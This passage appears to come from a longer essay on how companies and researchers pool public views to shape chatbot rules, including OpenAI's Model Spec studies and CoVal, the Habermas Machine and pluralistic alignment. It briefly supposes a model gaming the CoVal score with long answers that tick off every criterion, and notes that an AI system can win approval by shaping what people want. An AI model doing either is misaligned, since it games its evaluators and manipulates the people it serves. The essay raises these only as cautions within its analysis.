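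Huang and colleagues chose such examples to bring out differences, and they had no direct way to measure whether either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had yet to investigate how closely a model trained this way follows each principle. The experiment also left conflicts between principles to the model, because participants had voted on each statement separately. For example, a user can't always have both the most helpful answer and the most cautious one, and the votes don't show which matters more.

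### Later versions of Claude's constitution

When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in 2024, it said it had added a principle from this experiment to their constitution. The principle encourages respect for disability rights.

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of separate principles with a long document that explains the reasons behind them. Anthropic argues that a model can use good judgment in unfamiliar situations only if it understands why its developers want certain behaviour. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists several Claude models among its authors and acknowledges external reviewers. Willison (2026) noticed that two of the fifteen named reviewers were Catholic clergy. Anthropic says it sought feedback from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude, and expects to consult experts in fields such as law, theology and psychology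 again, but it describes no public vote.

The new format would also be harder to write by vote. Polis suits short statements that people can accept or reject one at a time. In a long argument, one passage depends on another, so separate votes on the parts could produce the kind of inconsistency that List and Pettit found in courts.

Anthropic has continued to survey people in other ways. It says in its *Public Benefit Report* (2026) that it asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI. Many wanted more time for life outside work. Hopes like these may influence what a company builds, but they are not rules for how a chatbot should answer a question.

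### Comparing OpenAI's rules with people's choices

In February 2025 OpenAI said that pilot studies with about 1,000 people had informed some changes to its Model Spec, although the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger effort that followed in August. The Model Spec is too long for most people to read and discuss in a survey, so researchers had people judge chatbots' answers and then worked out what those judgments implied for the rules.

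OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. The company selected artificial prompts on subjects where the best answer might be a matter of opinion. Each prompt came with four answers, one from OpenAI's GPT-4o model and three designed to reflect different realistic views of how to respond. Each participant ranked the answers to 5 to 20 prompts and gave reasons. Participants had to be able to read English, but they could explain their choices in their own language.

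The researchers then instructed a reasoning model, which they called the Model Spec Ranker, to rank the answers simply by applying the Model Spec. When the ranker used GPT-5 Thinking, it agreed with participants about 80 per cent of the time on average. If this figure counts pairs of answers, as OpenAI's later work does, chance agreement would be 50 per cent.

Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

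The 80 per cent figure depends on how the ranker interprets the Model Spec. For example, OpenAI notes that the rule that a model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the spectrum of opinion could support quite different rankings. OpenAI also warns that the ranker's earlier training on human preferences probably affects its interpretation. The ranker may therefore favour answers that people like even where the Model Spec doesn't call for them, which would make the document look more popular than it is. The choice of prompts may have made it look less popular, since people would probably agree more about everyday requests.

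OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into proposals. The first was automated: a reasoning model looked for patterns, suggested changes to the text and kept those that brought the ranker closer to participants' choices. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model then checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed that participants in one conversation would want a chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. However, a researcher couldn't read every response if many more people took part.

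The proposals then went to an internal review at OpenAI, which decided what to do with them. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) reproduces several of the outcomes:

| Subject | What many participants wanted | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience | Clearer permission | Adopted as a clarification |
| Political content tailored to particular people | More of it | Refused, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
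| Erotica for consenting adults | Permission | Postponed until further research and product work |

The rule used to allow "general" persuasive political content and now allows political content for a broad or unspecified audience, whatever the topic, politician or party. Both versions forbid exploiting the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. A user could therefore ask for a speech in favour of a basic income, but not for one that exploits a particular voter's fear of losing her job.

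OpenAI separates clarifications, which bring the wording closer to what the company already intended, from changes of principle. It is less willing to change rules with higher authority. In the Model Spec, the rules with the most authority are boundaries that users can't override, while lower ones are defaults, such as tone, that users can change. Public input is therefore most likely to affect behaviour that users already have some control over.

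### Criteria in people's own words

The August study recorded which answers people preferred and what they said about them. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) used the same participants to build a set of written criteria for each prompt. After ranking the answers, participants rated six criteria that an answer might meet from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and they could also write and rate their own. Language models then removed criteria that were unclear, irrelevant or self-contradictory, such as one asking for an answer to be neutral and take a side. About 15,000 criteria remained across 986 prompts.

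OpenAI released the data in two versions. CoVal-full keeps all the usable criteria, including those that conflict. CoVal-core keeps up to four for each prompt. To make it, the researchers used language models and human review to rewrite every criterion as something an answer should do, merge those that overlapped, and choose the ones with the highest average ratings that didn't conflict.

In one of the prompts, the user asks whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. The full version has 13 criteria, and the core version has four. Under the core criteria, a response should give evidence from real trials, present arguments on both sides so that the user can form a conclusion, avoid suggesting that poorer people are lazy, and discuss whether people would work less.

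One criterion that was dropped said the answer should stay neutral unless there is overwhelming evidence that basic income would help or harm the economy. Another called for thorough information on the positives and negatives so that the answer could come to "its" conclusion. The core version leaves the conclusion to the user in every case. This makes the list consistent, but it also settles a question on which participants seem to have disagreed.

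Researchers can use the criteria to score a chatbot's answer. In the full version, an answer's score is

sum of (average rating × n^¼) over the criteria it meets,

divided by the highest score possible, where n is the number of people who rated the criterion. The fourth root means that extra raters add weight, but less and less. If 16 people give a criterion an average rating of 5, it counts for 5 × 2 = 10. If one person writes a criterion and gives it 10, it also counts for 10. Participants never saw the criteria that others had written, so a single enthusiast can have as much influence as 16 people with moderate views, and nobody else has a chance to object. The core version's score is simpler, because it is just the share of the criteria that an answer meets.

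Hitzig and colleagues ran a second study, with 982 people and 140 of the prompts, to find out whether the scores match what people want. Of the 982, 685 had taken part before and 297, from 31 countries, were new. Participants ranked three answers to each prompt: the favourite from the first study, a version a model had rewritten to meet the criteria, and a version it had rewritten only to be clearer and more helpful.

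Individual participants preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. The scores were better at predicting the order produced by averaging everyone's rankings. They put 75 per cent of pairs in the same order as the crowd for the full version, and 76 per cent for the core.

These two figures differ partly because people disagree. If 65 per cent of people prefer the same answer in each pair, a score that matches the majority on every pair will still predict only 65 per cent of individual choices. The score was more reliable when two answers were far apart, and little better than chance when they were close.

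Agreement with the crowd's order was lower for the four original answers in the first study, at 0.61 for the full version and 0.58 for the core. Hitzig and colleagues caution against comparing the studies directly because the answers differed in number and range.

The two versions of the criteria put about 90 per cent of pairs in the same order, so the core list seems to lose little information about what the crowd wants on average. But a small minority hardly affects an average, so agreement could stay high even if the core list had dropped that minority's views. Hitzig and colleagues say that the core version often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among participants.

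In another prompt, a parent asks for help talking to a child about the family's "beliefs on being gay". One core criterion is that the chatbot should avoid expressing personal opinions, and another is that it should affirm that same-sex relationships are morally and socially as legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many people hold that view, but others don't, perhaps including the parent. The two criteria evidently counted as compatible under the selection process, though a reader might disagree.

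Hitzig and colleagues advise against treating a high score as proof of a good answer. A model trained to maximise the score could learn to write long answers that mention every item on the list without dealing with any properly. They present the criteria mainly as a way to see where people disagree, and note that anyone who objects to a criterion can remove it and recalculate the scores.

### Who counts as the public?

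CoVal consulted 1,000 people, but an average of only about 17 responded to each prompt. Even if those 17 were a random sample, an even split among them could be wrong by about 24 points, compared with about three points for most national percentages estimated from a random sample of 1,000. A third of participants were in the United States, so a typical prompt had about 11 people from the other 18 countries combined, which is too few to tell what people in Kenya or Chile want a chatbot to say about basic income.

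Recruiting more participants would not correct bias in how researchers selected them. OpenAI acknowledges that requiring people to read English introduced bias. Anthropic's experiment screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, after a pilot without that filter had produced poor data. Huang and colleagues assumed this wouldn't distort the results much, because 58 per cent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But a chatbot may also affect the other 42 per cent. The researchers also couldn't balance the sample by race with the survey company's tools.

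In *Who is the public?* (2026), Jessica Dai, who organised a conference on public feedback about AI at Berkeley that August, asks who should count as "the public". One candidate she considers is the people who use AI. Their conversations with chatbots show what they do in ordinary life, but usually not why or what happens afterwards. Companies keep most of these records private, which makes it difficult for outsiders to check what users want.

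Paid study participants can answer more detailed questions, but academic studies typically pay up to $10 an hour, less than the minimum wage in 30 US states, and the conference couldn't settle how this affects who takes part. Dai recommends treating polls only as a rough guide and reading their results to no more than one significant figure. Read that way, OpenAI's study shows that participants and the Model Spec Ranker agreed about 80% of the time, and finer differences between sections of the document mean little.

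A third option is to let anyone with a problem report it, instead of recruiting people to answer set questions. This could reveal harms that researchers didn't think to ask about. It would also give more influence to people with the time and confidence to complain.

The choice of whom to survey can change the result. One speaker at the conference presented polling in which AI experts and Claude users were generally positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans was generally negative. A company that surveys its own customers could therefore find much more favourable opinions than one that surveys everyone its products affect. Neither group is obviously the right one to ask, since users know more about what chatbots do, but people who avoid them may have good reasons.

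### Who decides what the public meant?

Even a perfectly representative group would have had limited control over these studies. Participants on Polis could propose new subjects, which moderators could remove. OpenAI chose the prompts its participants judged, so they could write a new criterion for an answer about basic income but couldn't make the company ask about another subject.

Participants also had no chance to correct OpenAI's interpretation of their views, because OpenAI never showed them its final proposals. It concedes that the proposals may therefore not match what people intended. For example, someone who prefers a chatbot's answer about a particular politician may not want a general rule about political content. OpenAI also accepts that a process with many automated steps may lack legitimacy, since people find such steps hard to interpret.

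Huang and colleagues offer a different argument for legitimacy, drawing on the philosopher Iason Gabriel. He argues that developers should look for principles widely regarded as fair, and that a fair procedure can help produce them. People may accept a rule they dislike if everyone had an equal say. On Polis, every participant could vote and contribute, and the researchers published their data and listed the choices they had made themselves. The researchers still controlled the procedure, including the moderation, the cut-off and the rewording.

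Neither company agreed in advance to be bound by what the public chose, so participants lacked what Coyne calls authority. Anthropic came closer, since votes largely determined what went into the public constitution, but it used that constitution for an experiment. OpenAI's participants supplied evidence for employees to consider. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) notes that the company made the final decision.

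Anthropic added the principle on disability, and OpenAI changed its wording on political content. Both changes were modest and easy for the company to accept. Still, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) goes somewhat too far in concluding that companies have explored democratic methods without meaningfully adopting them.

Outsiders have few ways to insist on more influence. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, argues that US laws regulating the contents of AI constitutions would run into the First Amendment's protection of free speech. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes a process for public participation in models that a country develops under its own control. Citizens would help revise the constitution continually instead of answering a single survey. The paper draws on political theory and citizen science, and offers the process as a starting point for discussion.

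OpenAI defends its veto mainly by arguing that participants judged single answers in isolation. One political message written for one reader may seem harmless, but a campaign could use a chatbot to produce millions of them, and the participants' rankings could not reflect that. This is a good reason not to treat the rankings as a vote on policy. But OpenAI also weighed product changes already under way in its internal review, and participants could not judge how much those mattered.

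OpenAI says that more consequential changes need further deliberation and expert advice. With tailored political messages, the company could have explained the risk to the people who had supported them and asked whether they still supported the messages.

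## Does discussion before pooling improve the result?

Some of OpenAI's participants might have changed their minds about tailored political messages if they had heard the company's reasons. A supporter of a basic income might want a chatbot to recommend it, but reconsider when a neighbour asks how she would feel about a chatbot that recommended against it to every voter. If many people would revise their answers after discussion, pooling their first reactions gives a result they would soon reject.

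Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, want powerful AI systems to follow people's final, considered judgments. They borrow the idea from the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who defined the will as the last desire or aversion a person has before acting. But ordinary preference training, as *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out, fixes annotators' preferences at the moment of collection, and the model keeps following them after people's views have changed.

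But discussion can also make a group's judgment worse. The Zurich students' guesses became much more alike without the group becoming much more accurate. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) lists other problems: some people are heard more than others, some exaggerate their views to pull the group towards them, and some keep quiet about unpopular opinions. Research on citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen members of the public discuss policy, has found that these assemblies can bring opinions together or drive them apart, and can lead to better or worse decisions.

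### The Habermas Machine

Tessler and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tried to keep the exchange of reasons while removing the social pressure. Their system, the Habermas Machine, takes its name from Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who argued that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Participants never talk to one another. For each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, a group of about five people goes through these steps:

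1. Each person writes a short opinion in private, 65 words long on average.
2. A language model writes a set of possible group statements, for example 32, based on all the opinions.
3. A second model, the personalised reward model, uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the statements.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects the best statements.
5. The participants rank these themselves, and the same voting rule picks a winner.
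6. Each person criticises the winner in private. The models produce revised statements, the participants vote again, and finally they choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The voting rule is the Schulze method, under which a statement wins if it beats every other statement in majority votes. If the majorities form a cycle, the method compares chains of majorities and measures each chain by its smallest majority. In the earlier cycle, 65 people preferred A to B, 75 preferred B to C, and 60 preferred C to A. A beats B directly with 65 votes, while the only chain from B to A goes through C and has a smallest majority of 60. A's chain to C through B has a smallest majority of 65, compared with C's direct majority of 60 over A, so A wins. Adding near-copies of a statement doesn't change the outcome under this method, whereas the nine paraphrases did under the Borda rule.

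In a follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) say that the simulated election did more than any other part of the system to make the statements popular. The reward model was small and old, but it predicted people's rankings better than a much larger general-purpose model, because the researchers had trained it on earlier participants' rankings.

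The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the UK. To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator. The mediators received training and a bonus for every statement their group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. The mediators were not professionals, and the comparison left out the critique stage. The machine's statements were also longer (126 words against 105), but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view.

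The critiques helped. Participants chose the revised statement over the original 64 to 68 per cent of the time. To test whether participants simply preferred whatever they saw last, the researchers ran another 50 groups in which some second-round statements came from a version of the machine that was not given the critiques. Participants ranked those statements lower.

### More agreement, but better judgment?

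Tessler and colleagues measured a group's agreement on a question as the difference between the percentages on each side, so an 80 to 20 split scores 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average after groups used the AI mediator. In one set of groups, the share that was unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Groups that only read and rated one another's opinions showed no change, so exposure to other views alone was not enough. Opinions also converged in rounds where the human mediator's statement beat the AI's, which suggests that mediation mattered more than AI.

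The statements reflected minority opinions as well as majority ones. People in the minority made up 29 per cent of their groups on average, and the researchers estimated from the wording that their opinions received 29 per cent of the weight in the first statements and 36 per cent in the revised ones. However, participants' own views moved more often towards the majority than away from it. The larger side grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds, and the smaller side in 20 to 26 per cent.

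In a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to represent the UK population, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent, while views on Brexit did not change. Nobody spoke, so pressure from a confident speaker can't explain these shifts. The researchers also found no sign that slanted statements had caused the shifts.

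These results don't show that the new opinions were better informed. The assembly heard no experts, and *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the machine gives participants no information. If all five people wrongly believed that a basic income had reduced employment in some town, the machine could write a statement that repeated the mistake, and all of them could endorse it. The experiments measured endorsement and agreement, and agreement had increased in Zurich too.

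Some critics object to agreement as a goal. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that Habermas never wanted deliberation steered towards consensus, and that optimising for it may conflict with people's freedom to reason together. Palomo Hernández argues that the training data, the optimisation target and the voting rule all build in a particular view of what deliberation is for. *Computation and Deliberation*, a blog post on the website of the computing magazine CACM, calls for AI to strengthen the human relationships in democratic debate, which is hard for a system that keeps people apart.

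Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of their disagreement. In their follow-up, they also concede that the reward model may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English, and that a statement meant to satisfy a thousand people could be short and bland. They suggest dividing the thousand into 100 groups of ten, finding a statement for each group, and then merging the statements ten at a time. People could check the result at every level, but the researchers have not yet tested this method.

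### Several statements instead of one

Another way to avoid blandness is to produce several statements instead of one. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) have a model write a small set of statements, each expressing one complete point of view. With 100 people and five statements, each statement represents 20 people.

Their fairness guarantee is called balanced justified representation. If every person could score every possible statement out of 10, the guarantee would rule out 20 or more people all giving the same other statement at least 8 while all giving their assigned statements less than 8. The same holds for any other threshold. With n people and k statements, the guarantee protects groups of at least n/k people. It covers every statement the model could have written, whereas an ordinary election covers only the candidates on the ballot.

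The method is simple if the model can find the right statements. It looks for a statement and a group of 20 people, chosen so that the lowest score anyone in the group would give the statement is as high as possible. It assigns the statement to that group, sets the group aside, and repeats the search with the remaining 80 people.

Suppose 20 people would all score another statement at least 8, but each received a statement they score below 8. Just before the method assigned a statement to the first of them, all 20 were still available, so it could have given them the other statement, with a lowest score of at least 8. The method always chooses the option with the highest lowest score, so everyone assigned in that round must have received a statement they score at least 8. That includes at least one of the 20, which contradicts the assumption.

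The guarantee is modest, because it holds if just one of the 20 has a good enough statement. Its proof also assumes the model predicts everyone's scores perfectly. A stronger guarantee would rule out any statement that all 20 prefer to the ones they have, but Fish and colleagues show that this is sometimes impossible.

In a trial, the researchers collected 100 US residents' opinions on abortion policy and produced five statements. They matched a second group of 100 people to the statements, 20 to each. Eighty-four of these people said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and one felt less than "well" represented.

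The number of statements given to a view also shows how common it is. The sequel, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), warns that a set with one statement for a policy and one against can mislead readers if far more people hold one view than the other. If 60 of 100 people wanted a chatbot to recommend a basic income and 40 wanted it to stay neutral, a fair set of five statements could have three from the first group and two from the second. That would describe the disagreement accurately, but the developer would still have to decide what the chatbot should do.

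### Asking which value is wiser

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, aim to have people vote on the values behind their preferences and slogans. They look for these values in what a person pays attention to when making a choice. Someone choosing a restaurant for reconnecting with an old friend may check that it is open and that it suits an intimate conversation. Only the second consideration counts as a value here, because it reflects something the person cares about beyond the practical task.

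The researchers recruited 500 people representative of the US population. Each chose one of three difficult requests to a chatbot, such as a Christian girl asking for advice about an abortion. An interviewer built on GPT-4 asked what the chatbot should consider in its answer. If someone replied "Abortion is murder", it might ask about a choice they had made or a person they admired. It then wrote a "values card" summarising what the participant paid attention to. One participant wanted the chatbot to help the girl find more experienced people in her life who could give her perspective.

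Participants then compared cards. GPT-4 wrote short stories about someone who moves from one value to another, and participants said whether that person had become wiser. A wiser value was supposed to clarify what really mattered about the old one, or balance it with another concern. If most people said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one for that kind of situation. The result, which they call a moral graph, had 85 values and 100 arrows.

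They ranked the values with PageRank, a method first used to rank web pages, which passes support along the arrows. *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, an earlier proposal from the same organisation, the Meaning Alignment Institute, explains the reasoning. If Alice thinks Betty's value is wiser than her own, and Betty thinks the same of Carla's, then Alice's vote can also count towards Carla's value. In democratic fine-tuning, a developer would train a reward model to check whether an answer follows the wisest values for the situation, and then train a chatbot on its scores. The 2024 paper stops before this training.

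89.1 per cent of participants felt well represented, and 89 per cent thought their own value had a fair place in the graph. The researchers also hoped that the method would recognise expertise without anyone naming the experts. As more people took part, the value most common among women who had considered an abortion rose in the PageRank order but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. This is encouraging, but the evidence covers only one value on one question.

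The stories are a bigger worry. GPT-4 wrote them to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, so participants may have been responding to a persuasive story. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Showing people stories that make the reverse change look like a gain in wisdom would help to test it.

The Meaning Alignment Institute says its method is unsuitable where one group has to win and another lose. Introducing a basic income is partly such a case, since some people would pay for it and others would gain. The method seems better suited to deciding how a chatbot should help someone think through the policy.

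### Are preferences the wrong target?

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, so a preference is evidence of what matters to someone and shouldn't itself be the target of training. An annotator may also be answering a narrower question than the developer thinks. For instance, most users might say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, without having considered whether it should write them.

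Discussion partly addresses this problem, because a developer could aim for the preferences people would have if they were better informed and had thought for longer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution but say that some changes in preference are not improvements in knowledge. People can lower their hopes to fit an oppressive situation, or come to want something addictive. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that an AI system can win approval by shaping what people want. A developer needs some standard besides the preferences themselves to tell good changes from bad ones.

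Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that everyone a system affects should negotiate standards that fit its role. A good assistant, for example, would respect its user's values, admit when two options are hard to compare, and refuse to harm other people.

But people also disagree about standards, and the moral graph settles these disagreements by majority vote on which value is wiser. Such votes can form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as happened in one small part of the 500-person graph. The results also depend on who votes and which pairs of values they see. Changing the target from preferences to values or standards therefore still leaves the problem of how to pool conflicting views.

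Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give three answers to this. They expect people to agree on standards more easily than on a ranking of every possible outcome. This is plausible, although people can agree on a general standard and still disagree about what it means, as with the "unbiased" chatbot. Where a system has little effect on outsiders, people who disagree can each use their own. Developers could also adopt standards that people *would* agree to, without an actual negotiation, but this gives a lot of power to whoever predicts the agreement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue more convincingly for treating preferences as evidence than for having avoided the need to pool. A developer who knows why an annotator prefers neutrality on basic income can better guess what that annotator would want on abortion, even if the developer counts votes in the end.

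### Sending an agent instead

Interviews, critiques and votes take time. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that an AI mediator can combine thousands of opinions, but each participant still has to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could replace people in the discussion.

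The researchers first ran 1,000 discussions in which agents representing simulated people had to write rules for large groups of AI agents. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. The researchers then chose a task that forces a trade-off, dividing a budget among four priorities on a topic in AI safety. On privacy, for example, more money for limiting government surveillance meant less for making sure people consent to the use of their data.

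In the main experiment, 746 people in the US tried three processes in random order, each on a different topic:

- **Single AI:** a model interviewed the person and wrote a budget on its own, also drawing on four mock interviews with simulated people.
- **Pluralistic agents:** an agent interviewed the person and then argued for them in a discussion with other agents, while another model drafted the budget.
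- **Direct discussion:** the person joined the discussion themselves, alongside four agents playing simulated people.

Participants were most satisfied with direct discussion, rating it 7.6 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.9 for pluralistic agents and 6.1 for the single AI. Anthis and colleagues report that the agents closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82 per cent of the gap in perceived fairness. The difference in perceived fairness between using an agent and taking part directly was small enough to be due to chance.

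The share of the gap that agents recovered depends on the measure. The 68 per cent figure matches the questionnaire that participants filled in after each process. The reported effects imply a share of about 58 per cent when participants compared all three processes at the end, and about 40 per cent for ratings they gave during the processes.

"Direct discussion" here also meant talking to AI agents. Participants split evenly when asked to compare agents with a discussion among real people. A process can feel fair without producing a good budget, and the study could not measure whether the budgets were good.

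Delegating discussion to an agent may also make people less likely to reconsider, since they aren't there to hear the arguments. Participants changed their own budgets by 13.9 percentage points on average after using an agent, compared with 15.4 after direct discussion. The gap is small, but some of both changes may be inconsistency, because people rarely divide a budget the same way twice.

Discussions between agents also have the problem of confident speakers, but in a different form. In 5,947 further discussions between agents representing simulated people, the researchers varied the instructions each agent received. They measured an agent's influence by how closely the final budget matched the one its person wanted. The score was 100 minus half the sum of the differences between the two budgets. For example, if someone wanted to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group chose 25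 for each, the differences add up to 40, so the score is 100 minus 20, or 80.

Agents had more influence when they were told to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Stating exact numbers also helped, more so without exaggeration. Agents that spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 had more influence, while those that ran on Mistral Large had less than the rest. Telling an agent to argue more analytically, or less, made no significant difference.

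People who know how to instruct an agent, or can afford a better model, could therefore get more of what they want without having better reasons. If everyone told their agents to be long-winded and stubborn, much of this advantage would presumably disappear, but the discussions would be worse. Four in five participants were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting how often each agent can speak, but they have not yet tested this. Such a limit would not stop an agent from being uncooperative, and participants with less cooperative agents tended to be happier to have an agent represent them.

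## Should many views lead to one model or to several?

A group dividing a research budget has to settle on one division, but a chatbot can describe several views in one answer or answer different people differently, and a developer can train more than one model. Attempts to reflect a range of human views instead of a single average are called pluralistic alignment, but they don't all have the same aim.

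### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of pluralistic model. An Overton pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. (The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time.) A steerable model can answer faithfully from a particular point of view, such as that of a culture or a school of philosophy. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as the members of some population would.

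Suppose that 50 per cent of a country's people want a basic income, 30 per cent want to try it in a few towns first and 20 per cent are against it. A user asks whether the country should introduce one:

- An Overton pluralistic model sets out all three positions in one reply.
- A steerable model, asked to put low taxes first, argues from that starting point and probably comes out against.
- A distributionally pluralistic model recommends a basic income in 50 per cent of its conversations, a trial in 30 per cent and neither in 20 per cent.

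No single reply can meet all of these aims. If every user gets all three positions, the replies can't match the share of people who hold each one. A reply that keeps to low taxes leaves out what most of the country thinks, and a position drawn at random ignores what the user asked for. The aims also conflict over rare opinions. If one person in a hundred wants to abolish all state benefits, a distributional model should produce that view in one conversation in a hundred, while an Overton pluralistic model may leave it out as too far from the mainstream. A developer can still choose different aims for different uses. Matching a population suits a model that simulates a survey much better than one that gives advice.

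Sorensen and colleagues describe problems with all three. Listing every reasonable answer can make weak positions look as well supported as strong ones. Steering a model requires someone to decide which views a user may ask for, and a broad label such as a nationality invites stereotypes. A model that matches a population will repeat harmful opinions if they are common in that population, and it is unclear which population a product like ChatGPT should match.

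Their definition of "reasonable" also mixes beliefs with preferences. An answer qualifies if suggestive evidence supports it or if large parts of the population agree with it. Popularity is a fair test of views on how much tax people should pay, but it can't settle which city is the capital of Pennsylvania. A developer could first check whether a question has a verified answer, but where the evidence is incomplete, as it is on employment, a popular mistake could still count as reasonable.

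### What researchers can show so far

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) reviews 70 works available by mid-October 2026. Only 29 name both an aim and a real population to test it against. The review counts a paper once for each combination it tested, which gives 18 entries on matching a population, 16 on steering and four on coverage of reasonable views. None of the four checks whether a model covers the views within a particular country or group. Wu and Bodhwani stress that these counts describe the papers that met their criteria, not the whole field.

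They also explain why good results can mean less than they seem to. A steered model may change its answers without getting closer to the people it is supposed to reflect. One way to measure the improvement is

D(default answers, group's answers) − D(steered answers, group's answers),

where D is the distance between two sets of percentages. Suppose 30 per cent of rural residents support a basic income. A model recommends it 50 per cent of the time by default and 10 per cent of the time when asked to answer as a rural resident. It was 20 points too high and is now 20 points too low, so the improvement is zero.

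A model can also match the overall opinion of a population while misrepresenting every group in it. If 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of another, equally large group favour a policy, a model that swaps the two figures gets the overall 50 per cent right but is wrong by 60 points about each group. A small overall error can hide a missing opinion too. If people split 70, 20 and 10 per cent between three answers and a model splits 70, 30 and 0, the model has misplaced only a tenth of the total but never gives the answer that one person in ten prefers.

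A model can raise its coverage by listing more views, including some that nobody holds, so a test should also check validity, the share of listed views that people do hold. If people hold four views and a model lists six, three of which match, it covers 75 per cent of people's views, but only 50 per cent of the views it lists are valid. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes two recent tests of coverage. OvertonBench relies on people's judgments of whether an answer represents a viewpoint. PluralEval groups the opinions found in real discussions and has a model judge which groups an answer expresses. Covering many views is different from keeping to the political centre, and *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) reports a moderate negative correlation between coverage scores and political neutrality.

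Steering had limits in 2025. *POW* (2025) reports that most of the models it examined would not or could not argue for authoritarian positions, or for views that combined right-wing economics with social liberalism. Newer versions of Meta's Llama covered more positions than older ones, so these limits may be easing.

The evidence can therefore support a narrow claim, such as that a model's answers to certain survey questions are close to those of people in one country, but showing that the model represents those people requires much more evidence.

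### Several reward models instead of one

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes training a set of weighted reward models to prevent preference collapse, where a narrow majority's answer crowds out the rest. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for any two answers, the weighted share of reward models that score the first higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it.

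In the earlier example, 55 annotators ranked a recommendation (A) first, a neutral answer (B) second and a recommendation against (C) last, while 45 ranked them B, C, A. The best single set of scores got all three percentages wrong. Two reward models, one for each ranking, with weights of 0.55 and 0.45, reproduce them exactly.

A large population doesn't require a large set of models. Suppose a developer could build k models, each copying the preferences of one randomly chosen annotator. If a share p of the population prefers one answer to another, the share of models that prefer it would estimate p with an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). With 25 models, the estimate would typically be within 10 percentage points of the true figure, whether the models represented a thousand people or a billion. But nobody can observe an annotator's complete preferences, and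 Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set of models is computationally intractable in general.

As a shortcut, they train one reward model on the percentages of votes, train the next to correct the errors that remain, readjust the weights and repeat. On four datasets, groups of only two to four reward models often matched the votes better than any single reward model could if it simply picked a winner for each pair. The gains levelled off at around six models. This comparison slightly favours the groups, since a single reward model's close scores can also represent doubt. The researchers used each reward model to rank 100 sampled answers to each of 50 prompts and found that the rankings differed, but they didn't train a chatbot on each one.

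The method doesn't require information about who the annotators are or which groups they belong to, but it can't infer this either. If half of a population ranks A over B over C and the other half ranks them in reverse, every pair splits 50 to 50. The same is true if half ranks A over C over B and the other half reverses that order. B is nobody's first choice in the first population and half the people's first choice in the second. Comparisons of two answers can't distinguish these populations, but rankings of several answers could.

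A developer who has trained a chatbot on each reward model can use the results in three ways:

- **Side by side.** The user sees an answer from each chatbot, or a statement that combines them. This suits open-ended advice.
- **The user's choice.** The user picks the chatbot that fits their outlook. Someone has to label the choices, and Wu and Bodhwani warn that a pattern that predicts people's votes need not correspond to any real community or value.
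- **A random draw.** The system picks a chatbot in proportion to its weight, much as random dictatorship picks an annotator.

Halpern and colleagues recommend the random draw mainly for creative work, and say that a neutral answer is often safer on highly contested subjects.

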